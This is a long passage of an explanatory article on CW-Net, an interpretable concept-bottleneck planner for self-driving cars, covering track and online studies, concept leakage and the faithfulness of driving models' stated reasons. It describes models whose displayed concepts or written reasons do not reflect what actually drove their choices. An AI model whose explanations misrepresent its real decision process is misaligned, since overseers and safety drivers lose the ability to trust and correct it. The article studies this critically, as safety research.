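The two diagnoses call for different repairs, and engineers cannot tell from a low BIKE reading which one is needed. If cyclists were merely rare in the recordings, Motional could add more recordings of them. But more recordings would not help a planner that cannot receive a cyclist's position. Engineers would first have to add that input and retrain the encoders, and then retrain CW-Net's classifier and reward layer.

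A low reading can still be a useful warning. If the classifier is wrong and the planner is handling cyclists well, a driver who slows down loses a few seconds, but a driver who trusts a planner that is ignoring cyclists is relying entirely on the backup. Even if only one low reading in ten reflected a real fault in the planner, slowing down near cyclists would be sensible during a test.

A low BIKE reading is correct when no cyclist is near, so it is a warning only when there is a cyclist near the car. This makes it harder to notice than the stopped-vehicle reading at the cone, which jumped just before the car halted. With the cyclist, the display did not change, and the driver had to realise that the BIKE reading should have risen.

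The warning also depends on someone choosing the right concept in advance. With the preprint's set of eight concepts, which leaves out BIKE, the car would have stopped in the same way, but the dashboard would have had no cyclist reading to alert the driver. And if a concept's reading were usually low because of a bad classifier rather than a bad planner, drivers would probably learn to ignore it.

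### Why the driver slowed down

Starting more slowly gave the backup system an easier task. The distance a car needs to brake from speed v, with a constant deceleration a, is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 8 metres to stop from 8 metres per second but only 2 metres from 4 metres per second. In the second round, the car started closer to the cyclist, which offset some of the benefit of a lower speed, although a car whose planner was slow to pull away was unlikely to build up much speed.

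Kenny and colleagues conclude that the driver's increased caution was warranted, and the analysis of the planner supports this. It is less certain that the display caused that caution. The preprint refers only to "the driver" in its account of the incident. It reports interviews with four safety drivers and an engineer, but doesn't say how many of the four took part in the cyclist tests. Even four drivers would be too few to estimate how a typical driver would respond.

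The driver's behaviour changed over a series of similar tests, so practice could also have contributed. Repeated safe stops would normally make someone more relaxed, which is some evidence that the display caused the change. But if the emergency brake acted late and hard, the driver could have felt this and decided to approach more slowly, even without looking at the screen. The researcher directing the tests was also in the car and could have influenced the driver by remarking on the BIKE reading or showing interest in it.

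The preprint presents the move from running starts to standing starts as the driver's response to the explanation. The driver was free to choose a comfortable speed, but starting from a standstill at a closer point is a different procedure, and the preprint does not say who decided on it. If the team had already planned slower starts for the second round, the change would be weak evidence about the driver's beliefs.

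A better test would use more drivers and show the BIKE reading to only half of them, chosen at random. All the drivers would make the same number of approaches, and the researchers would record the speed at which each driver switched on self-driving mode. If both groups slowed down equally, practice or the feel of the braking would be the likely cause. Testing the same driver first with the reading and then without it would not work, because a driver who had learned that the planner ignores cyclists would still remember it.

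Such a test could also measure how long drivers take to notice. MIT AeroAstro suggests that a driver who knows about the fault could slow down or take over sooner in similar situations. But in the preprint's tests, the driver became aware of the low reading only over time, after the car had driven towards the cyclist at the higher speeds.

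## Online experiments on whether explanations help people predict the car

Only a few people watched the dashboard during the track tests, and they shared the car with the researcher directing the study. Kenny and colleagues ran an online experiment to find out whether other people would change their minds in the same way. The experiment's figures come from the 2024 preprint.

The researchers recruited 120 people and showed them videos of the stops at the pickup zone, the traffic cone and the cyclist. One group also saw CW-Net's explanations, while the control group learned only that the car had been trained on human demonstrations. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's first belief about the stop, such as that the cone had caused it, on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for stronger agreement.

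The average rating was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. The preprint also gives the effect size, which expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much people within each group differ anyway. Its measure is Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{explanation}}}{s}$$

The two Ms are the group averages, and s is the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of ratings within a group. The overall d was 1.58, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 a large effect.

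| Stop | Concept | Cohen's d | Chance that a person without the explanation agrees more with the driver than a person with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup zone | CLOSE | 0.83 | 72% |
| Traffic cone | ASV | 1.04 | 77% |
| Cyclist | BIKE | 1.39 | 84% |
| Overall | | 1.58 | 87% |

The last column, which is not in the preprint, follows from d if the ratings form a bell curve. It would be 50% if the explanations made no difference.

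The overall effect is larger than any of the three effects behind it, probably because the researchers averaged each person's ratings before comparing the groups. A single rating depends partly on chance, such as whether someone misread the question, and averaging cancels some of that out. Ratings then vary less within each group while the gap between the groups stays about the same, so d rises. The effect of a typical single explanation was closer to 1.1, the average of the three.

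With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on each of the three effects would be about ±0.4. The results are good evidence that all three explanations changed people's ratings, but much weaker evidence that the cyclist explanation was more persuasive than the one at the pickup zone.

People who saw the explanations gave an average rating of 3.37, a little below the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average they mildly doubted the driver's belief. If the ratings were spread equally widely in both groups, about three in ten of the people who saw explanations still leaned towards the driver's view.

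### What a lower rating measures

The explanation contradicted the belief that participants were rating. In the cone video, CW-Net's explanation was a stopped vehicle, and participants rated whether the cone had caused the stop. They could give a low rating just by noticing the conflict, without forming any idea of how the planner works. They may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to agree with the explanation.

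According to Kenny and colleagues, the driver's first belief was wrong in all three incidents, so a participant who distrusted every statement about the car would have got the best possible result. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed stops that the driver had understood correctly. Suppose the car stops for a van in its lane and the driver says so, but the dashboard shows a high CLOSE reading because of parked cars nearby. If people then agreed less with the driver, the explanation would have made their understanding worse, but the result would count as a success on a measure of disagreement alone.

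Agreement also fell on the question about the incident that the researchers left out of their main results, where CW-Net's explanation named the wrong cause. This question is the most informative in the experiment because even a wrong explanation lowered agreement, so lower agreement on the other three questions can't establish that people understood the car better. Leaving it out did not make the results look better, since its effect went in the same direction as the others.

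The driver's first belief at the pickup zone may have been correct, so it was reasonable for a participant to keep some faith in it.

Kenny and colleagues asked people to rate the driver's first belief rather than the correct one. Both groups could judge the first belief from the video, though only one group had seen an alternative to it. Asking about the correct belief would also have been a problem, because one group had just seen the answer on the screen and the other would have had to guess it. A high rating would have shown mainly that people had read the explanation.

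The sentence for the control group was not entirely neutral, either. Human drivers often stop at pickup zones and certainly stop for cyclists in their way, so people who learn that the car imitates human drivers have good reason to think it stopped for these things too. If the sentence raised the control group's ratings, part of the measured effect came from the sentence and not from CW-Net. It might have lowered the ratings for the cone, since people seldom stop for a cone at the side of the road. A third group that saw only the videos would have shown how much each statement changed people's ratings, and in which direction.

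### From agreement to prediction

A safety driver needs a mental model of the car mostly to predict what it will do next. The experiment could have tested these predictions directly by describing a new situation after each video and asking people whether the car would stop. The right-hand columns below give the answers each belief leads to.

| Stop in the video | New situation | Driver's first belief | Belief suggested by CW-Net |
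|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup zone | An empty pickup zone with no parked vehicles | Stops | Drives on |
| Traffic cone | The same spot without the cone | Drives on | Stops |
| Cyclist | Another cyclist in the car's way | Stops | Stops, if the backup works |

For the pickup zone and the cone, the two beliefs lead to opposite predictions, so a prediction question would distinguish people who had understood the explanation from those who hadn't. For the cyclist, both beliefs would lead people to predict a stop. They differ in how much a driver should rely on the car stopping, which a yes-or-no prediction would miss. Yet the cyclist video had the largest effect on agreement, so the size of a change in agreement is a poor guide to how much better people would become at predicting the car.

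A better question about the cyclist would be how confident people are that the car will stop, or how fast they would let it drive. Their confidence and the speed they would allow should both fall once they know that only a backup system is reacting to the cyclist.

### Nine experts and 30 nonexperts

The published paper tests prediction more directly. The Rundown AI reports that the paper's online experiments examined whether explanations helped people anticipate the car's behaviour, and found that they did. MIT AeroAstro writes that the explanations "significantly improved" people's ability to predict that behaviour.

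Neither account gives an effect size. "Significantly" here means only that chance alone would seldom produce a difference as large as the one observed. With enough people and videos, an improvement from 70% to 72% correct could be significant, as could one from 50% to 80%, which would matter far more to a safety driver. The preprint's figure of 1.58 doesn't show how much predictions improved, because it measures agreement with a wrong belief.

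One of the published experiments had nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. Results from nonexperts alone would be less convincing, because members of the public know very little about self-driving cars and almost any information might help them. An engineer who has worked with planners for years already knows that a car can stop for a reason nobody on the street can see, so if the concepts still improve that engineer's predictions, they add something to expert knowledge.

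However, nine people are too few to measure that improvement well. If every expert made predictions both with and without the explanations, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size was about 1.1 or more. If the experts were split into groups of four and five, it would have to be above 2. A clear improvement among the experts would be impressive, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that the explanations didn't help them. Motional's experts may also have known this planner, and anyone who knew that it received no cyclist data would not have needed a low BIKE reading to be careful around cyclists.

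### Situational awareness

The other published experiment was about situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what is likely to happen next. Researchers commonly divide it into three levels. For example, a driver sees a cyclist ahead (perception), realises that the cyclist is drifting into the car's lane (comprehension), and expects the two paths to cross within a few seconds (projection).

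Situational awareness concerns the present moment, while a mental model, such as "the car doesn't plan for cyclists", applies across situations. The two depend on each other, because a driver who sees a cyclist but misunderstands the planner will still wrongly predict what happens next.

Researchers often measure situational awareness by stopping a video or simulator without warning, blanking the screen and asking questions, such as where the nearest vehicle was, why the car had slowed down and what it was about to do. They then compare the answers with the recording. This is more objective than asking people how aware they felt, since people can feel well informed and be wrong. Questions about what the car will do next, which the CW-Net researchers used in some form, test projection.

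The Rundown AI reports that the researchers analysed data from 99 participants who passed attention checks, simple questions that identify people who are clicking through without watching. These checks matter more online than in a laboratory because researchers can't see whether participants are looking at the screen. The participants who passed were also more attentive than the average person who signed up, and perhaps more attentive than a safety driver several hours into a shift.

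### Why speed and steering are a better comparison

The participants in this experiment saw either the concept explanations or information about the car's speed and steering. This is a much stronger baseline than the one in the preprint, a sentence about human demonstrations that is the same for every stop and so can't help anyone predict the next one. Speed and steering change from moment to moment. A car that is slowing steadily will probably stop, and one whose wheels are turning left will probably go left.

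People shown the concepts predicted the car better than people shown its speed and steering, which suggests that the concepts gave them information that speed and steering did not. This was in doubt because the concepts might have conveyed little more than the car's speed. In the preprint's tests, SLOW was the concept that the classifier recognised best, and both CLOSE and ASV were linked to speed.

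Both groups also saw a changing display, which the preprint's control group did not. This makes it less likely that the concepts helped only because any live information keeps people attentive, or because a detailed display makes a study feel more serious.

The concepts still have one advantage over a speedometer. A speedometer shows the car's current speed, while CW-Net calculates its concepts from the path the planner has chosen for the next stretch of road. If the planner has just decided to brake, the concepts can change before the speed does. People might predict better because the display reveals the plan early, whatever the concepts are called. To test this, an experiment could show a third group the planned speed for the next few seconds, with no concepts. If that group predicted as well as the concept group, the benefit would come from seeing the plan rather than from the explanation.

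### What the participants were predicting

A person was driving during the recordings on public roads, so the interpretation of the results depends on what counted as a correct prediction. If participants had to predict what the recorded car did next, they were predicting a human driver's actions using concepts from a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers. Success would then show that the concepts describe traffic well enough to be useful. But the recordings could not show the planner's own faults, such as stopping on an empty stretch of road.

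If participants instead had to predict which path the planner would choose, the planner's faults would affect which answers were correct. The test would then resemble an open-loop simulation, because participants could learn that the planner had selected a braking path but not see the result of braking. MIT AeroAstro's statement that people became better at predicting "how an autonomous vehicle will behave" fits this second design more closely.

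### Surprising events

The Rundown AI reports that predictions also improved during surprising events. This is the most relevant result for a safety driver, because people can usually predict ordinary driving without understanding the car, by assuming it will carry on as before.

An average over all situations can therefore hide an explanation's benefit. In an invented example, two groups watch 100 clips, ten of which contain a surprise.

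| Display | Correct on 90 ordinary clips | Correct on 10 surprising clips | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and steering | 87 | 2 | 89% |
| Concepts | 86 | 6 | 92% |

The overall difference is only three percentage points, but people shown the concepts anticipated three times as many surprises, which are the moments when a safety driver may have to take over. A display could also have the opposite effect, raising the average by helping people predict routine turns but not unexpected stops.

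Surprise also affects how quickly people react, because drivers generally respond to a hazard when they notice that events no longer match their expectations. A driver who firmly expects the car to slow for a cyclist may treat the first second without braking as normal, and so react later than one who already doubts the planner.

The result depends heavily on which surprises the researchers chose. They had selected the track incidents because the explanations had been useful there, and choosing clips the same way would make the concepts look more helpful than they are over a whole day's driving. Choosing the surprising moments before looking at the concept readings would avoid this. The number of different events also matters. If 99 people all watch the same five surprises, the experiment can measure quite precisely how the concepts helped with those five, but five is a small sample of the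 surprises a car can produce.

The clips should also include misleading readings. Most of the preprint's ASV and CLOSE detections were false alarms, so a participant who trusts the display will sometimes expect a stop that doesn't happen. The experiment should compare how many surprises the concepts help people anticipate with how many false expectations they create.

### From a correct prediction to taking over

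Even if explanations greatly improve prediction, a driver still has to look at the display at the right moment, work out what the reading implies, decide to act, and brake or steer correctly to prevent an accident. Someone watching a video at home has no steering wheel and nothing else to do, and can wait for a clearer sign without consequence.

Time is probably the biggest difference. Drivers take in simple facts quickly but need longer to anticipate how events will affect the road ahead, according to the UK government's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*. That research concerns cars with automated lane keeping, whose regulations give a driver 10 seconds to take back control after the car asks. A safety driver gets no such request when the planner ignores a cyclist. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 30 metres while the driver spends three seconds interpreting a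 percentage, and it needs another 12.5 metres to stop if the driver brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared. That would be too late to stop for a cyclist 35 metres away.

A driving simulator can test these steps together. Wang (2026), for example, had 48 participants use one to study how different displays affect takeovers when a car fails to detect a hazard and gives no warning. For CW-Net, a simulator could hide cyclists from the planner on some drives and switch off the backup braking, which would be too dangerous with a real cyclist. Half the drivers would see the concepts, and the other half would see speed and steering. The researchers would record when each driver braked, how close the car came to the cyclist, and how often drivers took over when nothing was wrong.

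A drop in simulator collisions would not show how much collisions would fall on the road, where drivers are bored for longer and failures are much rarer. The Rundown AI writes that it "remains unestablished" whether CW-Net reduces crashes. Measuring that would require comparing test cars with and without the display over a very long distance, because trained safety drivers crash so rarely that a short trial would probably record no crashes in either group.

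## Built-in concepts compared with explanations added afterwards

An explanation can help people even if it doesn't affect the driving. At the pickup zone, the original planner chose the path and the parallel version only displayed concepts, but the driver still learned something useful from them. A company could therefore ask why it should change a working planner to build concepts into it.

### The case for building concepts in

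The best-known argument for doing so comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin objects to using a second, simpler model to explain one that nobody can read. The second model cannot match the first in every case, because if it did, it could replace the first. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

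Rudin also disputes the assumption that black boxes are more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, a readable model is often just as accurate. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

CW-Net avoids the first objection because the car follows the path CW-Net picks, so the explanation comes from the model that makes the decision. If CW-Net were used only to explain the black-box planner, it would be unreliable about one time in 20, since the two chose the same path in 94 to 95% of cases. CW-Net only partly meets Rudin's demand, because the encoders that feed it are still black boxes.

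CW-Net's design follows the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their networks grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It first estimates features that a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs, then works out the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the network missed a bone spur can correct that one value and get a new grade.

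Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, survey more than 100 works on these models, about half of them from 2025. They divide a concept bottleneck model into three functions, which run in sequence:

$$z = g(x), \qquad c = h(z), \qquad y = f(c)$$

Here g turns the input, x, into a row of numbers, h turns that row into concept values, c, and f computes the answer, y, from c. In CW-Net, the frozen encoders are g, the concept classifier C is h, and the new reward layer R' is f. The design assumes that c contains everything in x that matters for the answer.

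This separation helps with debugging because an engineer can check h and f in turn. A wrong answer can occur because h detects a concept that isn't there, or because f produces the wrong output from correct concepts. Checking f is easy only if f is simple. Knab and colleagues note that it is often a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept counts.

In their preprint, Kenny and colleagues base their argument for causal faithfulness on the same structure. The concepts are the only input to the final score, so they can't merely describe a decision that the planner reached some other way.

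### The case for explaining afterwards

If a company replaces the reward layer of a planner that has already driven thousands of test miles, some of the test results no longer apply. The new layer may make the same choice 19 times out of 20, but nobody knows beforehand when it will choose differently, so the company may have to repeat its tests. A post-hoc method leaves the planner unchanged. Engineers can run several such methods on the same recording and compare the results, and after an accident an investigator could use a method that didn't exist when the car was driving.

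Post-hoc methods can also test causes. Knab and colleagues describe concept activation vectors, which look for a concept inside a network that has already finished training. To use one on Motional's original planner, engineers would collect the rows of numbers for some paths that approach a stopped vehicle and for some that do not. They would find the direction, v, that best separates the two groups, push a row z slightly in that direction, and see what happens to the score:

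$$S = \frac{R(z + \varepsilon v) - R(z)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small number. If S is strongly negative, the original reward layer marks a path down as it comes to look more like "approaching stopped vehicle". If S is near zero, small changes in that direction hardly affect the score.

The same method could have checked the explanation at the pickup zone. The dashboard there showed that the planner's numbers contained something that C read as closeness to another vehicle, but not whether the old reward layer responded to it. With a direction for closeness, the engineers could have found out without altering the planner. However, if the example paths near other vehicles are also slow, the direction v will point partly towards low speed.

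Concept activation vectors still need examples of a concept that somebody has thought of. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each row of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large stock, none of which anyone chose in advance. Engineers look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and try to work out what they have in common. Where the car braked both with and without the traffic cone, this method might have found a feature for a certain shape of kerb or a marking on the map. CW-Net could not have displayed such a feature, because its list of names is fixed.

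The two approaches can be combined. MIT News describes a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features a trained model relies on. A language model then describes these features in plain words, and the result is used to build a concept bottleneck model. De Santis, one of the researchers, warns that a model trained for performance "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". Using the method on Motional's planner would require some adaptation, because the method describes features from images and the planner receives a list of objects.

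Kenny and colleagues accept part of the case for post-hoc explanation, since they built the parallel version and argue that such explanations are often faithful in practice. This is reasonable, because C and R take the same row of numbers as input. But a driver wants to know about one particular stop, and an explanation from a method that is often faithful could still be wrong about that stop.

The parallel version also has an advantage, because its classifier only has to identify situations. In the main version, the classifier must also help R' rank the paths, so training can lead the concept values to carry information that their names do not cover.

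### How leakage arises

Leakage is easiest to see in a small invented example. A bus has stopped ahead, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb just behind it. Path A stops behind the bus in the middle of the lane. Path B stops at the same distance from the bus but drifts towards the pedestrian, so the black-box planner ranks A higher. CW-Net here has a single concept, ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle"). Both paths come within 10 metres of the bus, so the correct label is 1 for both.

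If C gives both paths an ASV value of 0.95, R' has to score them equally and cannot copy the planner's preference. If training then lowers the value for B to 0.85, the classifier is still right about B when its outputs are counted as yes or no. But R' can now multiply ASV by 20 and score A higher than B, at 19 to 17.

| | Same ASV for both paths | Different ASV |
|---|---|---|
| ASV for path A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
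| ASV for path B | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Concept loss (sum for both paths) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Planner loss | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The concept loss rises slightly, because 0.85 is slightly further than 0.95 from the true value of 1, but the planner loss falls by far more. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so it pushes the model towards the values in the right-hand column.

The car then keeps away from the pedestrian, and the dashboard shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 95%. The label is true, and the planner used that number. But the planner chose A over B because of a 0.10 gap related to the pedestrian, for whom there is no concept, and a driver can't tell this from the screen.

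Some differences of this kind are harmless. If path A ended 3 metres behind the bus and path B ended 9 metres behind it, a higher value for A might just mean that A is a clearer case of approaching a stopped vehicle. A difference is leakage when the value depends on something outside the concept's meaning.

Knab and colleagues trace the problem to concept lists that leave out something the task requires. The missing information can be lost at the bottleneck, which lowers performance, or leak through in the concept values, which maintains performance but makes the explanation worse. A longer list of concepts or a more complicated f can restore performance without leakage, but both make the model harder to interpret.

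The effect can be large. Image classifiers with a random set of concepts have reached accuracy comparable to that of the best concept bottleneck models, so high accuracy is not evidence that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. Accurate labels don't rule out leakage either, because a concept value can be accurate and still carry information about the concept's surroundings.

Leakage also depends on how the parts are trained. Knab and colleagues distinguish three schemes. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, so it can't learn to use a gap between 0.95 and 0.85. In sequential training, h learns the concepts first and then stays fixed while f learns from its outputs. f can use stray information already in those outputs, but training doesn't push h to add more. Joint training adjusts both at once, as in the bus example, and Kenny and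 colleagues used it for CW-Net. Some newer methods add a further loss that penalises leakage. Until recently, reducing leakage usually lowered accuracy somewhat.

### Testing CW-Net for leakage

CW-Net's results in the preprint look like those of a leaky model. Its concept labels were poor, with an average F1 score of 0.31, yet it chose nearly the same paths as a planner that used the whole row of numbers. Its eight concepts don't include pedestrians or traffic lights, the kind of gap that Knab and colleagues associate with leakage.

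The same results could occur without it. Many scenes are easy, and a crude description may be enough to pick the right path. The labels could also be poor because of the cut-off. Suppose C gives ASV a value of 0.9 for every path that approaches a stopped vehicle and 0.6 for every path that doesn't. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier detects a stopped vehicle for every path, so its precision is very low. But the values still separate the two kinds of path perfectly, and R' can use them as the name implies.

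To tell these possibilities apart, engineers could replace C's probabilities with the true labels, which they can calculate for every path using the rules that produced the training data. They would have to retrain R' on these labels first, because it has never received inputs of exactly 0 or 1. If the new R' still matched the black-box planner about as often, the named concepts would be enough to explain the choices. If it matched much less often, the old R' must have relied on something in the probabilities that the labels don't contain.

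Agreement is certain to fall somewhat, because many of the 146 paths share the same labels and R' would score them equally. A fair test would therefore count a success whenever the planner's choice is among the paths tied for first place. The test could also replace the yes-or-no labels with true measurements, such as the distance to the stopped vehicle. If the measurements restored the agreement, the extra information in C's values was probably about how strongly each concept applied.

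A quicker version leaves C in place and rounds its outputs. Rounding to whole percentages would show whether the dashboard numbers are precise enough to account for the car's choice, and rounding to 0 or 1 would show whether the concept names alone are enough to account for it.

An engineer could change one concept at a time, as with ASV at the traffic cone, to test whether R' treats its value as its name implies. Raising only BIKE ("close to cyclist") for one path should usually lower that path in the ranking. If the path rises in half the scenes, R' is using the value for something else. The engineer could also add a pedestrian to the planner's list of objects at a spot that changes none of the labels. If ASV changes and the ranking changes with it, ASV is leaking information about the pedestrian into the ranking.

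Leakage also makes corrections risky. In the bus example, a driver might see that the bus has pulled away and want to set ASV to zero for both paths. That would correct the error about the bus but also erase the only information about the pedestrian.

Even without leakage, CW-Net can't explain why the planner recognised a concept, as the stop at the traffic cone showed. Post-hoc methods can help find what drives a concept's value. For example, an engineer could delete one object or map feature at a time and watch how the ASV value changes, instead of the final score.

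### Driving models that explain themselves in words

Since the first CW-Net preprint, much of the research on self-driving cars has moved to vision-language-action models. These are large neural networks that take in camera images and text and produce text and a path for the car. Their text can describe situations that no list of eight or ten concepts would cover. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with explanations in natural language, which he calls "understandable but may not be accurate".

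An explanation added afterwards may not reflect why the car acted as it did, and this was a fair worry about the first systems. In 2023 the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which described what the car was doing and why but did not drive it. Kenny and colleagues cite LingoQA, a set of questions and answers about driving videos that Wayve researchers built, as an example of language models giving post-hoc explanations. In 2024 Wayve introduced LINGO-2, a single model that produced both the commentary and the car's path, and drove on public roads. Using one model for both makes it more likely that the words and the driving have the same causes, but it does not guarantee that the path depends on the words.

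The chip company NVIDIA went further with Alpamayo. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short statement of its reasons before producing a path. Each step can use everything before it. The model's successor, Alpamayo 1.5, plans 6.4 seconds ahead as a series of 64 points. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) gives an example of the reasons accompanying such a path: "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones."

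To make the two outputs agree, NVIDIA added a second stage of training after the model had learned from examples. This stage rewarded the model when its path matched its stated decision and when another AI model rated its reasoning as good. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this improved consistency between reasons and actions by 37%. But the part that draws the path can still use the images directly instead of relying on the words, a bypass that CW-Net's reward layer lacks.

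Motional has also moved towards language. With researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, it built nuReasoning, a public dataset of difficult driving situations. Motional (2026) released it on 8 September, six days after the CW-Net paper came out. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Each clip centres on a moment when something unusual made the car change its behaviour.

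The reasons in the dataset are themselves post-hoc explanations. A Gemini model from Google received each scene and the path the car then took, and wrote an explanation of the decision. Human experts checked the model's output and agreed with about 85% of the explanations of decisions before making corrections. Huang and colleagues say that these explanations describe observed behaviour and do not recover what the driver intended. A model trained on them therefore learns to produce sensible-sounding reasons for a manoeuvre.

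Huang and colleagues found that training on such reasons improved a driving model called nuVLA. It scored 65.0 out of 100 on planning when trained without any reasoning, and 73.1 when trained with all three kinds in the dataset, which cover where things are, what to do, and what would happen if the car did something else. The test was open-loop, so it didn't measure how the model would handle its own mistakes.

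In these tests, nuVLA planned a path directly from its internal numbers, which the training had changed, without writing any reasons. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that first wrote out its decision and reasons, then based the path on them. It drove no better, scoring 70.2 against 70.9 for the silent version with the same kind of training, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers 17 metres in 1.7 seconds. If the silent version also wrote a reason, the path would not depend on it, just as the path in CW-Net's parallel version does not depend on the concepts.

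### Whether stated reasons match the driving

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. The nuReasoning results are about whether reasoning is functional.

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, one from before the second stage of training and one from after. An annotator judged whether each stated reason fitted the scene. The later version often predicted the path better even where its reasons had stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is poor evidence of better explanations.

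A more direct test is to edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They kept the camera images the same and had each model produce a new path from the edited text. In one edit, "nudge left" because of a truck on the right became "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. In another, they deleted all the text.

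A model might react to any change in wording, so Manalu and colleagues also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. To put the result on a common scale, one can divide it by how far the path moves when the model's cameras go blank:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}}{d_{\text{blank}}}$$

where each d is an average distance between the new path and the original one. They also checked, without any editing, how often a model that said it would go left or right produced a path that ended on that side. The table gives the results for the three models that they tested on the same set of scenes.

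| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | Less than 1% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched the one described in its text, and on a second set of scenes it did so in 187 of 202 cases. Yet the content of its written reasons had little influence on the path, and deleting the text had more effect than reversing its meaning. The text and the path probably agree because they share a cause, such as the driving instructions that the model receives along with the images. As Foutter and colleagues point out, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

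Alpamayo 1.5 shows nearly the reverse. False reasons changed its path by up to a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, so the words have some causal influence. But it drove almost exactly the same without any reasons, which suggests that it can get most of the information it needs from the images. Its statements about left and right matched its paths no better than chance.

That last result may make Alpamayo look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, but many of Alpamayo's statements describe small moves within a lane. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right around a truck and still finish well to the left of its original heading. Measuring the path against the lane's centre line would be fairer. The finding that edited reasons have only a limited effect doesn't depend on this measure.

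Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images. When they erased an object that a model had given as its reason, the model's new explanation no longer mentioned it. But the new path didn't always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right for a stopped truck to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

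CW-Net would pass part of this test by design. R' doesn't receive images, so without the concept values it would have nothing to rank the paths with. The paraphrase test would be harder. In the bus example, changing ASV from 0.95 to 0.85 changes which path wins, even though both values mean "yes, a stopped vehicle". Unlike a language model, whose answer may not depend on its stated reasons, CW-Net has to use its concepts, but their values may carry information other than what the concepts' names describe.

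### Extending CW-Net to other driving models

Kenny and colleagues write in the preprint that their approach can work with "arbitrary pre-trained deep neural networks". That would include vision-language-action models and other end-to-end models, in which a single network plans the path from camera images. Extending CW-Net to such models matters especially to Motional, because its robotaxis no longer use a separate planner like the one in the study. However, The Rundown AI reports that the researchers' project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, so far tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner.

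The parallel version should be easy to extend, because engineers can train a classifier to read concepts from the internal numbers of any neural network. They would need labels, but a program could calculate many of the same tags from, for example, the object positions and maps that come with nuReasoning. The result would be a post-hoc explanation, so someone would have to test experimentally whether the concepts had anything to do with the driving.

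The main version depends on Motional's old planner scoring a list of finished paths, which many newer models don't do. A few concept values can be enough to rank existing paths, but Alpamayo draws its path from scratch. That path has 64 points, each with a position and a heading, for a total of 192 numbers. Ten probabilities could not specify them unless the values also carried a great deal of information beyond the concepts they are named after. If the designers also gave the images to the part that draws the path, they would bring back the bypass that makes Alpamayo's stated reasons unreliable.

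Foutter and colleagues face the same difficulty. In their strictest definition of faithful reasoning, the path depends only on the last step of the model's reasoning, such as "turn right", just as CW-Net's score depends only on the concepts. But "turn right" doesn't include the position of the kerb, so they treat the definition as an ideal and instead train models to be consistent, using a second model to check for contradictions between the scene, the reasons and the path. In artificial scenes with rare events, their model responded to changes 1.6 times as much as a leading alternative.

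A compromise would be to have an end-to-end model generate several dozen paths and let CW-Net choose among them. The concepts would still be guaranteed to determine the choice, but the choice would matter less because the end-to-end model would already have done most of the planning. If all of its paths braked, the concepts couldn't make the car drive on. The fault in the old planner's trajectory generator exposed the same weakness.

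End-to-end models would also make a false concept reading harder to interpret. In the test car, engineers could compare the ASV reading with the perception system's list of objects to see which part had made the mistake. A model that goes straight from images to a path may have no such list, so engineers could tell from a false reading that something had gone wrong, but the reading wouldn't help them find the fault.

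CW-Net's main version is therefore most likely to carry over to planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths, including end-to-end planners that do so. Models that generate a single path would need a different kind of bottleneck, and testing them for leakage would matter even more, because generating a path takes far more information than ranking one.

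## What real-time explanations offer safety drivers, passengers and engineers

A concept reading's usefulness depends on who sees it and what they can still change. A safety driver may have a second or two to prevent a collision, a passenger usually can't control the car, and an engineer can spend weeks investigating a single unexplained stop.

### Taking over in time

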